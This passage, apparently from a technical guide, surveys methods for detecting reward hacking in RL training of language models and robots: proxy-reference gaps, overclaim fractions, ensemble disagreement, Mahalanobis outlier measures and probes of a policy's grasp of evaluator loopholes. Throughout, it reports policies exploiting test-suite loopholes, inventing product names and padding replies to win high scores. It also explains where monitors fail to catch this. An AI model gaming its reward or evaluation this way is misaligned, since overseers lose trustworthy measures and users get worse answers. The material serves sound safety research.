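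At the end of training, the rolling correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097. Both values are bad, but neither clearly shows the collapse. The correlation stayed near zero throughout training, which shows that the reward had little to do with correctness from the start. It does not show when answers disappeared.

The reference score itself hid most of the damage because it gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Before training, the model answered 90% of the questions and got 55.6% of those right, for an average score of about 0.10. After training, it answered 11% and got 65.7% of those right, for an average of about 0.03. The share of all questions answered correctly fell by 43 percentage points, but the reference score fell by only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. A reference score that counted a missing answer as a failure would have shown the collapse.

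The regret gap's factor a comes from roughly the first 48 of 476 training steps, when the two scores should move together. But between steps 15 and 45, the proxy score rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. If the two scores move in opposite directions over the steps used to calculate a, then a is negative, and later losses in quality reduce the regret gap instead of increasing it.

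Sahoo and Shenk also report that a third diagnostic, a score for how lawyerly a response looks, failed. The score depended almost entirely on length, which also raised the reward, so it rose to 0.98 out of 1 and stopped distinguishing between responses. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must not share features with the reward it monitors. The study used one model and one training run.

### Criteria that only the proxy accepts

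When a judge grades against a rubric, a team can compare its verdicts with a more trusted judge's on each criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The **overclaim fraction** is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the reference judge rejects.

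On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak, which is much stronger evidence of a real decline. The medical peak is the best of many noisy checkpoints and is probably high partly by luck, so the three-point fall would probably look smaller if the team measured that checkpoint again.

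If every criterion counts equally, the overclaim fraction relates to the gap in a simple way:

gap in pass rates = overclaim − underclaim,

where underclaim is the share of criteria that only the reference judge accepts. At step 600 on the medical questions, the training judge passed 87.7% of the criteria and the reference judge 48.7%. The difference of 39.0 points consists of 41.5% overclaim minus 2.5% underclaim. The gap would be zero for a judge that overclaimed 20% of criteria and underclaimed another 20%, so the overclaim fraction can reveal errors that cancel out in the gap.

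The overclaim fraction and the score gap can move in opposite directions. The method the paper is named after leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion. With about half the criteria left out, the smallest model's overclaim fraction on the medical questions fell from 57.6% to 55.3%, while its gap grew from 50.0 to 52.5 points and its average reference score stayed at 16.3%. This is probably because the score weights some criteria more heavily than others, while the overclaim fraction counts them all equally. For the 8-billion-parameter model the two measures agreed, and leaving out half the criteria raised the reference score late in training by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science.

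Comparing individual criteria also shows where quality is falling. After ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter model did worst on medical criteria about considering the patient's context, with a reference pass rate of 31.3%. Leaving out half the criteria raised this to 44.0%. A team can use such a pattern to identify which part of the rubric to inspect, which it could not do from a single gap of 40 points.

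### Whether a biased judge could produce the divergence

Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores can also be wrong, and the gap could come from its strictness. Yang and colleagues argue that the evidence is in how the curves move, not in the size of the gap. If each judge's score equals the true quality plus a fixed bias, a change in quality moves both scores by the same amount, and the gap stays equal to the difference between the biases. A consistently harsh reference judge can therefore make the gap large, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

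This argument is valid for a bias that adds the same amount to every score. But a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts reports a pass rate of FPR + J × true rate, so its bias depends on the true rate. Suppose the training judge has a J of 0.8 and the reference judge a J of 0.4, and the true share of criteria met rises from 30% to 50%. The first judge's pass rate rises by 16 points and the second's by 8, so the gap widens by 8 points even though both judges' error rates are fixed and the policy has improved. Fixed error rates can't make the two scores move in opposite directions as long as J is positive for both judges, so a falling reference score is better evidence than a growing gap.

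The argument fails when the reference judge's bias depends on the outputs. Suppose the bank's assistant learns to write longer and better replies, and careful human graders would raise its score from 6.0 to 7.0. The training judge gives the same scores as those graders would. The reference judge deducts points for length, and its deduction grows from 0 to 1.5 points as the replies get longer, so its score falls from 6.0 to 5.5. The curves diverge as they would if the assistant were exploiting the training judge, but the error is in the reference judge's scores.

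The comparison can also miss a real decline in quality when both judges share a bias. Suppose the assistant learns to fill its replies with bullet points and their quality falls from 7.0 to 6.0, but both judges come to overrate them by 1.5 points. Both scores then rise from 7.0 to 7.5, and the comparison shows no problem. Shared biases are a serious concern because training often changes the features of the outputs that judges are known to favour or dislike.

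Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their claims would not hold if the reference judge had a bias that changed with the outputs, and they offer other evidence. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on the science questions all of them reached the length limit. The reference judge also comes from a different company than the training judge, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Having people grade a few dozen outputs from the peak and from the end of training would be a more direct test. If people also prefer the earlier outputs, bias in the reference judge cannot be the whole explanation.

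### Comparing whole distributions of scores

The gap compares averages, but the policy learns most from the replies that score highest, and a reward model can be wrong about those while its average looks right. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, therefore compare the full distributions of the two scores. They first standardize each set of scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then compute the **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD):

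MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(p, g).

p and p′ are two proxy scores, g and g′ are two reference scores, and k is a similarity function that equals 1 for identical scores and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. If the proxy and reference scores have the same distribution, a proxy score and a reference score are on average as similar as two proxy scores or two reference scores, so the MMD is zero.

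Suppose a proxy gives 90% of replies a standardized score of 0.33 and the rest −3, while the reference gives half of all replies 1 and the other half −1. Both sets of scores have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so comparing their averages shows no difference. The MMD is well above zero because the two distributions have different shapes.

Wolf and colleagues used the measure to study training in rounds, in which the team collects new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, retrains the reward model and optimizes the policy again. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. The gap between mean scores narrowed from round to round. The MMD fell early in each round but rose again as the policy moved further from its starting point, most steeply in the first round. Mean scores alone would have made the later rounds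 look better than they were.

If a team standardizes the scores afresh at each checkpoint, the MMD does not change when the proxy raises every score by the same amount, because standardizing removes any difference between the means. Like the Wasserstein distance, the MMD also does not depend on which reply received which score, so it can stay low even when the proxy ranks replies wrongly. It can therefore supplement the gap and the correlation but not replace them.

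The same experiments suggest that reward model exploitation is hard to undo when it is detected late. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, policies that had already exploited their reward model often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it discards the earlier training.

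### Exploitation that averages hide

All of these measures can miss a policy that improves on most prompts and gets worse on a few. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compares scores for the same prompt at successive checkpoints and classifies each transition by whether the proxy score, from a learned reward model, and a judge's score rose or fell. Claude was the main reference judge, and an OpenAI model was the second. The next table gives the counts for PPO without a KL penalty, the most aggressive setting. It omits 136 of the 256 transitions because at least one of the two scores stayed the same.

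| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score rose | 26 (stable alignment) | 37 (reward hacking) |
| Proxy score fell | 30 (proxy under-alignment) | 27 (optimization collapse) |

In one transition that counts as reward hacking, the prompt was a request for advice on tax software. The earlier reply named H&R Block and TurboTax, and the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy score went up, while one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4.

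The rate of reward hacking was 14.5% in this setting, with a 95% interval of 10.2% to 18.8%. It was about 11% when the reward included a penalty for the reward model's uncertainty, but the interval for that reduction includes zero. Abahana then repeated the classification with each checkpoint's average scores. In 3 of 12 settings, the averages showed no reward hacking although individual prompts did. Those three settings had 19, 12 and 1 prompt-level cases, so the discrepancy in the third depends on a single reply.

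The principle is sound, since an average can rise while some of its parts fall. But much of what the study counts as reward hacking may be noise. Each judge scored each reply once, usually with a whole number from 1 to 10, and even a tiny change in score counted as a rise or a fall. If the changes in the two scores had been unrelated, the table would still contain about 34 cases of reward hacking, compared with the actual 37. The counts do show that this proxy was a poor guide, because with a good one, most cases in the table would be in the two cells where both scores move the same way.

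Abahana also reports that 38 of the 64 prompts showed reward hacking more than once, and takes this as a sign that failures concentrate on particular prompts. However, 127 cases scattered at random over 64 prompts would also leave about 38 prompts with two or more. A team using this method should have the judge score each reply several times and ignore changes smaller than the judge's usual noise. Requiring a change of at least 0.2 points cuts the study's cases from 127 to 86 and removes the four cases among the checkpoint averages.

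The two judges' average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions. This is another weakness of averages, because when they barely change, the choice of reference judge can determine whether a transition counts as progress or exploitation.

Abahana also tested whether a prompt's current state predicts reward hacking in the next transition. A logistic regression used the previous scores, the reward model's uncertainty, the KL divergence, and the length and variety of the reply. Its ROC-AUC was 0.821, meaning that it gave a random case of reward hacking a higher risk score than a random other case 82.1% of the time. Its average precision, the precision averaged over possible alarm thresholds, was 0.256, compared with 0.066 for guessing. At the reported threshold, the regression flagged 79% of the reward hacking cases, but five out of six alarms were false.

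Even this modest result is probably optimistic. Abahana split the rows at random into training and test sets, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both. The strongest predictor was a high previous score from the judge, and a low previous proxy score also raised the predicted risk. Unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average, even if only noise has changed, so the model may have partly learned to predict noise. The policies were also about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

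### When the reference score never falls

A robotics experiment provides firmer evidence that an average can hide exploitation. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates from camera images the probability that the robot has completed its instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, which provided a reference free of judging errors.

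Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When training used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a physical robot, training on Robometer's scores also raised both rates, with success rising from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

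If a team had used the success rate as its reference score, the correlation with the proxy would have looked healthy because both rose. Robometer's mean score went from 0.32 to about 0.46 and the success rate from 0.17 to 0.27, so the gap between them grew only from about 0.15 to 0.18.

Checking the reward model's accuracy beforehand wouldn't have helped much either. Robometer gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognise. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

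Luo and colleagues explain the result with a known formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(score / β).

When optimization is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt earned the average score of its type and β were 0.5, successes would grow from 17% to 30% of attempts, wrong-drawer failures would grow from 14% to 23%, and the remaining failures would shrink from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even if the reward model scores them below successes, as long as it scores them above attempts that do nothing useful.

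Stronger optimization can make the reference score fall again. In a restricted version of the drawer task, wrong-drawer attempts received the highest evaluator scores. GRPO training concentrated on those attempts, and the success rate fell in both runs. A falling reference score is therefore one of two patterns that exploitation can produce, and the other can appear first.

The formula also gives a test that a team can run before training. The team lets the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, labels each as a success, a failure of the suspected kind or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. If the suspected failures score higher on average than the outcomes they can replace, training is likely to make them more common. Luo and colleagues applied the test in nine studies, and its prediction was right in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training.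 In a cube-stacking task, the test flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

The bank could apply the same test to its assistant. Suppose the assistant sometimes blocks the wrong card and tells the customer that the problem is solved. If the judge gives these replies a 7, vague replies a 4 and correct replies an 8, training will probably produce both more correct replies and more wrongly blocked cards. The share of solved cases would rise throughout training, so the bank would have to count wrongly blocked cards separately. This only works for failures that someone has anticipated. The robotics team knew from earlier work that reward models could give high scores to actions on the wrong object.

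## Detecting exploitation from signals inside the models

Researchers have looked for signs of exploitation in the models themselves to avoid relying on reference scores. These signals require different kinds of access to the models. KL divergence requires only the probabilities that the policy and its starting model assign to each response. Disagreement requires scores from several reward models, and outlier detection requires the internal state of a reward model. Probing requires saved checkpoints of the policy and sometimes its activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an output.

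### KL divergence from the starting policy

KL divergence takes almost no extra work to monitor. PPO for language models usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, so the training code already computes log [π(y) / π₀(y)] for every response, and the team only has to plot the average.

The average KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the movement did any harm. Suppose training changes two of the bank assistant's habits. It now addresses customers by name in 99% of replies instead of 1%, and it blocks the wrong card in 5% of cases instead of 1%. If the two habits are independent, the harmless change in how it addresses customers adds 4.5 to the KL divergence, about a hundred times as much as the 0.04 added by the harmful change in card blocking.

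Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the mismatch can be far more extreme when a proxy's errors make its scores heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax), so extreme values are rare but not negligible. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while their true quality is no better than that model's.

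The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the chance of a score above t to 1/t, leaving the policy otherwise unchanged. The average score then rises by roughly 1 or more, however large t is. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

(1/t) × log [(1/t) / original chance of a score above t].

The next table works this out for two distributions of the starting model's scores.

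| Original chance of a score above t | t | New chance | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 100 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.082 |
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| e^(−t) (light-tailed) | 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| e^(−t) (light-tailed) | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires a smaller KL divergence as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. Raising the chance of a score above a million to 0.01% would add 150 points to the average at a KL divergence of only 0.003. With the light tail, the required KL divergence stays near 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a small KL divergence always means a small gain in proxy score.

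To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were approximately normally distributed, and so light-tailed. Its scores on random text were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. They could not search every sequence, but these reward models show little sign of the catastrophic case.

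Even with heavy tails, the theorem proves only that such policies exist. Reinforcement learning finds exploits by sampling them, and a policy would almost never sample a one-in-a-trillion response. A bounded score also rules out the catastrophe. If the bank's judge grades from 1 to 10, an exploit that appears in 0.01% of replies can add at most 0.0009 points to the average.

Ordinary exploitation can occur without heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens. In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, the reference scores fell instead, probably because the errors were not independent of quality. Exploitation can also continue while the KL curve is flat. Many training setups hold KL divergence near a target, and a policy can still raise its score at that divergence by making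 its exploits more severe and giving up quality elsewhere.

### Disagreement among several reward models

A reward model's errors depend partly on chance details of its training, so separately trained models may overrate different responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which determines the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. They combined the five scores in three ways:

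mean: the average score

worst case: the lowest score

uncertainty-weighted: the average score − λ × the variance of the five scores

A team can also plot the variance by itself as a health measure, after putting the reward models on a common scale. In the example below, five reward models score three replies from the bank's assistant. Only the first reply is good, and λ is 0.5.

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance | Uncertainty-weighted |
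|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the delivery date | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Long apology | 2.5, 2.3, 0.1, 2.4, 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| Empty list of bullet points | 2.4, 2.5, 2.3, 2.6, 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 2.39 |

Three of the five models overrate the apology. It still ranks above the good reply under the mean, but not under the other two rules, and its high variance would raise an alarm. All five models overrate the bullet-point reply, so it ranks first under every rule and has the same variance as the good reply.

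Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the reference score never fell with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but it fell with the mean when labels were noisy. In PPO training, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reference score.

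The worst-case rule protects a policy only if at least one reward model doesn't overrate the exploit. As with a panel of judges, models with the same training data and base model are likely to share errors, such as a preference for bullet points learned from the human raters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues stated this limit in the title of their 2023 study, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

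*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reduced the compute that ensembles need by replacing three separate reward models with one that has three output layers. Policies trained with it reached similar reference scores. This is useful for training, but it doesn't establish that disagreement among the three outputs is as informative as disagreement among separate models. The outputs share everything below the last layer, so they probably share more errors than separate models would.

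Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared ensembles with their own reward model, InfoRM. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred responses from a Llama 2 7B policy trained with InfoRM to those from the same policy trained with each alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Alternative | Helpfulness prompts: InfoRM won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: InfoRM won / lost |
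|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 58.5% / 13.9% | 63.6% / 7.6% |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 44.0% / 17.7% | 49.1% / 16.3% |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 48.7% / 15.6% | 53.6% / 13.1% |

The ensembles did better against InfoRM than a single reward model did, but a simple KL penalty did even better on harmlessness prompts. Miao and colleagues also found that ensembles reduced the number of exploited responses but did not eliminate them.

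The ensemble supplied the reward in all these experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about whether disagreement works as an alarm. Abahana's study, described earlier, also found no clear reduction in reward hacking from an uncertainty penalty. A team that monitors disagreement should choose reward models with different base models and training data, and keep at least one out of the reward.

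### Outliers in the reward model's internal representation

The internal state from which a reward model computes its score is a long vector of numbers, and exploited responses may produce unusual vectors even when their scores look normal. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, redesigned the reward model to make such responses easier to find. They inserted a bottleneck, a vector of typically 128 numbers, from which a small network computes the score. For each response in a training pair, the loss adds a penalty to the usual preference loss:

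β × KL(the response's vector ‖ a standard Gaussian).

Here the vector is a small random distribution, and the penalty discourages encoding information about the response. The reward model therefore tends to keep what helps predict human preferences and discard the rest.

Miao and colleagues found that exploited responses tended to lie far from the starting model's responses in this space. Their first measure of this distance is the **Cluster Separation Index**. To compute it, they group the policy's responses into clusters, multiply each cluster's size by the distance from its center to the nearest response from the starting model, and add up the results. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. Their stopping rule ends training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. The rule counts changes in either direction,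 so a sudden fall would also stop training. The index has no natural threshold and grows with the number of responses. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay.

### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

The 2025 paper replaces the index with the **Mahalanobis Outlier Probability** (MOP), which has a statistical baseline. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the starting model's responses through InfoRM, and fit a Gaussian to their vectors by computing the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ.
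2. For each response from the current policy, with vector s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Convert d² to a p-value, the probability that a response from the fitted Gaussian would lie at least that far out. If the vectors have k dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.
4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01.

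The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance by the usual spread in each direction. In a two-dimensional example, the starting model's responses have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, with no correlation. A response 2 units from the mean in the first direction has d² = 1 and a p-value of 0.61, which is ordinary. A response 2 units from the mean in the second direction has d² = 16 and a p-value of 0.0003. With Llama 2 7B on one dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated exploited responses from the others, while the two groups' Euclidean distances overlapped heavily.

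If a policy hasn't changed and the Gaussian fits well, about 10 of 1,000 responses should have p-values below 0.01, and chance would rarely move that count outside 4 to 16. A count of 80 gives a MOP of 8% and is strong evidence that the policy now produces responses the starting model rarely or never did. That is roughly 70 more than expected, but the test can't identify which responses are the extra ones or show that any of them exploit the reward model.

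The 1% baseline is also correct only if the team knows μ and Σ exactly. A covariance matrix in 128 dimensions has 8,256 separate entries, and errors in estimating them make new responses look too distant. Even if the vectors were perfectly Gaussian, about 14% of new responses from the unchanged model would have p-values below 0.01 after a fit to 1,000 responses, and 1.4% would after a fit to 10,000. Miao and colleagues also fit the Gaussian only to responses within a high-probability region, which shrinks the estimated spread and can add more false outliers. A better baseline is therefore the MOP computed on a second batch of responses from the starting model.

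### Evidence for the outlier measure

Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four language models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and prompts from 15 datasets. In every combination, exploited responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policy's other responses. They also tracked the MOP during training for all four models on three datasets, and for Llama 2 on all 15. With ordinary reward models, the MOP typically stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. On two datasets, stopping a Llama 2 run when the MOP rose produced a policy that GPT-4 judged better than those produced by finishing the run or using a KL penalty.

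GPT-4 also labeled the exploited responses. Its prompt defined three signs of exploitation (severe repetition, excessive caution in response to harmless questions, and wandering far from the question) and required an answer of "Yes", "No" or "Invalid". These are familiar failures that noticeably change how a response looks. A fluent reply that invents the name of a tax program, or tells a customer that the right card is blocked when it isn't, would show none of them. The tests are therefore good evidence that the MOP detects conspicuous degeneration, but little evidence about subtler exploitation. The results are also mainly plots of separated groups, whereas a team choosing an alarm threshold needs to know what share of outliers are exploited and what share of exploited responses are outliers.

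The measure depends heavily on InfoRM. Outliers in the internal space of a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to exploited responses. A team can still train its policy with a standard reward model and run the policy's responses through a separate InfoRM, as Miao and colleagues did. The same approach could work for the bank, which can't access its rented judge's internal state. But the bank would have to collect preference data and train an InfoRM solely as a monitor, and any preference for long apologies in that data could carry over to the monitor.

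### Unusual but good responses

Training is meant to produce better responses than the starting model's, and some of these will be unusual. Miao and colleagues found that responses without signs of exploitation mostly stayed close to the starting model's. This is reassuring about typical responses, but a stricter test would use responses chosen to be both unusual and good.

Genuine improvement can also raise the MOP, because the score comes from the same vector as the distance. If the score is a linear function of the vector, a response that scores k standard deviations above the starting average has a Mahalanobis distance of at least k. If genuine improvement raised every response's score by three standard deviations and changed nothing else about the vectors, about 4% of responses in 128 dimensions would have p-values below 0.01, instead of the expected 1%. Larger changes, such as a new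 ability to answer in another language, could raise the MOP much more.

The opposite error occurs when a policy exploits a behavior the starting model already had, as with the wrong-drawer failures in the robotics experiment. The MOP checks whether each response is unusual, so it could miss a familiar failure that becomes more common. Comparing the average vector before and after training might reveal this change, but wouldn't show whether it was harmful. Someone still has to read a sample of the outliers and some ordinary responses that earned high scores.

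### Penalizing distance during training

Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a training penalty, which they call **IBL regularization**:

training reward = InfoRM score − γ × Mahalanobis distance.

A KL penalty discourages any change in word probabilities, whereas the bottleneck penalty lets the policy change its wording as long as the bottleneck vector stays within its usual range. Under simplifying assumptions, including a linear score, the bottleneck penalty can be shown to be equivalent to training on the lowest score that any plausible set of reward model weights would give, which is in effect the worst-case rule for an infinitely large ensemble.

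For Llama 2 7B on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy with this penalty in 57% of comparisons and the policy with InfoRM and a KL penalty in 13%. On harmlessness prompts the margin was much smaller, 30% to 24%. The MOP stayed low in runs with the penalty, but this is weak evidence that the runs were healthy, because training directly reduced the distance that the MOP measures.

### Probing the policy before exploitation becomes frequent

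Outlier measures react only after exploited responses have appeared. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) look for an earlier sign in the policy, an ability they call PRIME. PRIME has three components: assessing whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the evaluator will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could be accepted.

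Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One loophole lets a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. A complete test suite provided the reference score. Because the evaluator was ordinary code, the results may not carry over to reward models or LLM judges.

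To measure PRIME, Beigi and colleagues built a fixed set of problems with candidate solutions, including exploits that passed at least 80% of the incomplete tests but less than 10% of the complete ones. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a problem and a solution, without any test results, and asked:

- whether the solution solves the problem;
- whether a limited evaluator would probably accept it;
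- whether there is a concrete way it could pass despite being wrong.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of exploits for which all three answers earned at least 4. Human annotators agreed with the two models' labels on 92% of the examples they audited. The problems and solutions never change, so a rise in the score reflects a change in the policy. The team uses the set like an anchor set, but to test the policy rather than the judge.

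| Approximate training step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | Assessment of correctness passes its threshold |
| 47 | Prediction of the evaluator's verdict passes its threshold |
| 100 | Pass rate on the complete tests peaks at 49% |
| 103 | Explanation of exploits passes its threshold |
| 124 | Combined PRIME score passes 0.35 |
| 164 | At least 25% of the policy's solutions are exploits, at two checks in a row |

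By the end of training, about 65% of solutions were exploits and the pass rate on the complete tests had fallen to 12%. The PRIME score gave about 40 steps' warning of frequent exploitation. The threshold of 0.35 is descriptive, although nearby values gave the same order of events. More importantly, the warning came after the reference score had peaked, so a team that regularly ran the complete tests might have noticed the decline at about the same time. PRIME is most useful when reference scores are too expensive to collect often, though the team still needs some of them to build the fixed set.

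Beigi and colleagues then tested whether PRIME helps predict later exploitation when the current exploitation rate is already known. They used 200 checkpoints from before exploitation became frequent. The table shows the average exploitation rate 20 steps after those checkpoints.

| PRIME score now | Exploitation now under 5% | 5% to 15% | 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
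| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

One policy had a high PRIME score but almost never exploited the tests. It went on to exploit them more than a policy that had a low score but was already exploiting them in 15% to 30% of solutions. This is the strongest evidence that the score can forecast exploitation. However, nearby checkpoints from the same run are similar, so 200 checkpoints provide much less evidence than 200 separate runs would.

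### Ability to exploit and actual exploitation

The probe tests whether the policy can find the flaw in a solution supplied by someone else. A good code reviewer could do this without submitting flawed solutions, so a high score shows an ability that may not affect behavior. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests. The exploitation rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. An alarm for current exploitation based on this score would have been wrong throughout this period.

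It did indicate how easily exploitation could return. After the policy had trained for 80 steps on the complete tests, the researchers restored the flawed ones, and exploitation was frequent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A team that repairs its evaluator and sees exploitation disappear should therefore be careful about reusing the policy with another imperfect evaluator. In other runs, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. The policy concentrated on the remaining one, and its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before it used the exploit more often.

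The relationship between the score and exploitation also varies between models. Llama 3 8B Instruct finished with a PRIME score of 0.82 and an exploitation rate of 48%, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a slightly lower score, 0.78, but a higher exploitation rate, 65%. Both measures stayed low for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A team would need to set the alarm threshold separately for each kind of policy. A strong model that can already review code well might start above a threshold chosen for a weaker one.

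Reading the policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before a solution, was less sensitive than asking direct questions and missed about a third of the understanding of exploits that the questions revealed. Activations gave the earliest signal. For each component of PRIME, the researchers averaged the activations for answers graded 4 or 5 and subtracted the average for answers graded 0 or 1. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space, and projecting an activation onto it gives a score before the policy writes anything.

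These scores separated high-graded from low-graded answers well, with ROC-AUC values of 0.85 to 0.90. They also crossed their thresholds four to seven steps before the direct questions did. Removing all three directions from the activations cut the exploitation rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy in a separate test, but it also made ordinary failures more common.

The activation probe has a practical drawback as an early warning. Beigi and colleagues computed its directions at step 200, after exploitation had become common, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. A team monitoring a new run would need directions from an earlier run in which exploitation had already appeared, and would have to check that they still work on the new policy. The direct questions avoid this problem. The bank could show its assistant some overlong apologies and ask whether they help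 the customer and whether the judge would grade them highly. But this test needs examples of the exploit, so it cannot cover one that nobody has found yet.

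## Raising an alarm over time and telling judge drift from system drift

A team that recomputes a health measure after every new score has to decide each time whether to raise an alarm. Ordinary significance tests are poorly suited to this because their error rates assume a single test at a time fixed in advance. An alarm about falling scores also doesn't show whether the product got worse or the judge changed.

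### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

If nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and every further test adds another chance of one. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the combined risk when researchers retest accumulating data at regular intervals.

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
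|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten independent tests would have a combined false-alarm risk of 40%. The actual risk is lower because each test reuses the earlier data, but it keeps rising towards 100% as testing continues. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes an example from a commercial dashboard for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. The two versions were identical, but the dashboard's "chance to beat baseline" rose above the 95% threshold during the test.

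A dashboard that tests only recent scores can be even more prone to false alarms. Suppose a team tests the latest 50 scores at the 5% level each time a new one arrives. A stream of 1,000 scores contains 20 windows that don't overlap, and those 20 tests alone have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test, such as 1.06% for ten planned tests or 0.75% for twenty. This suits a clinical trial with scheduled reviews, but a monitor has no planned last test.

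### Control charts

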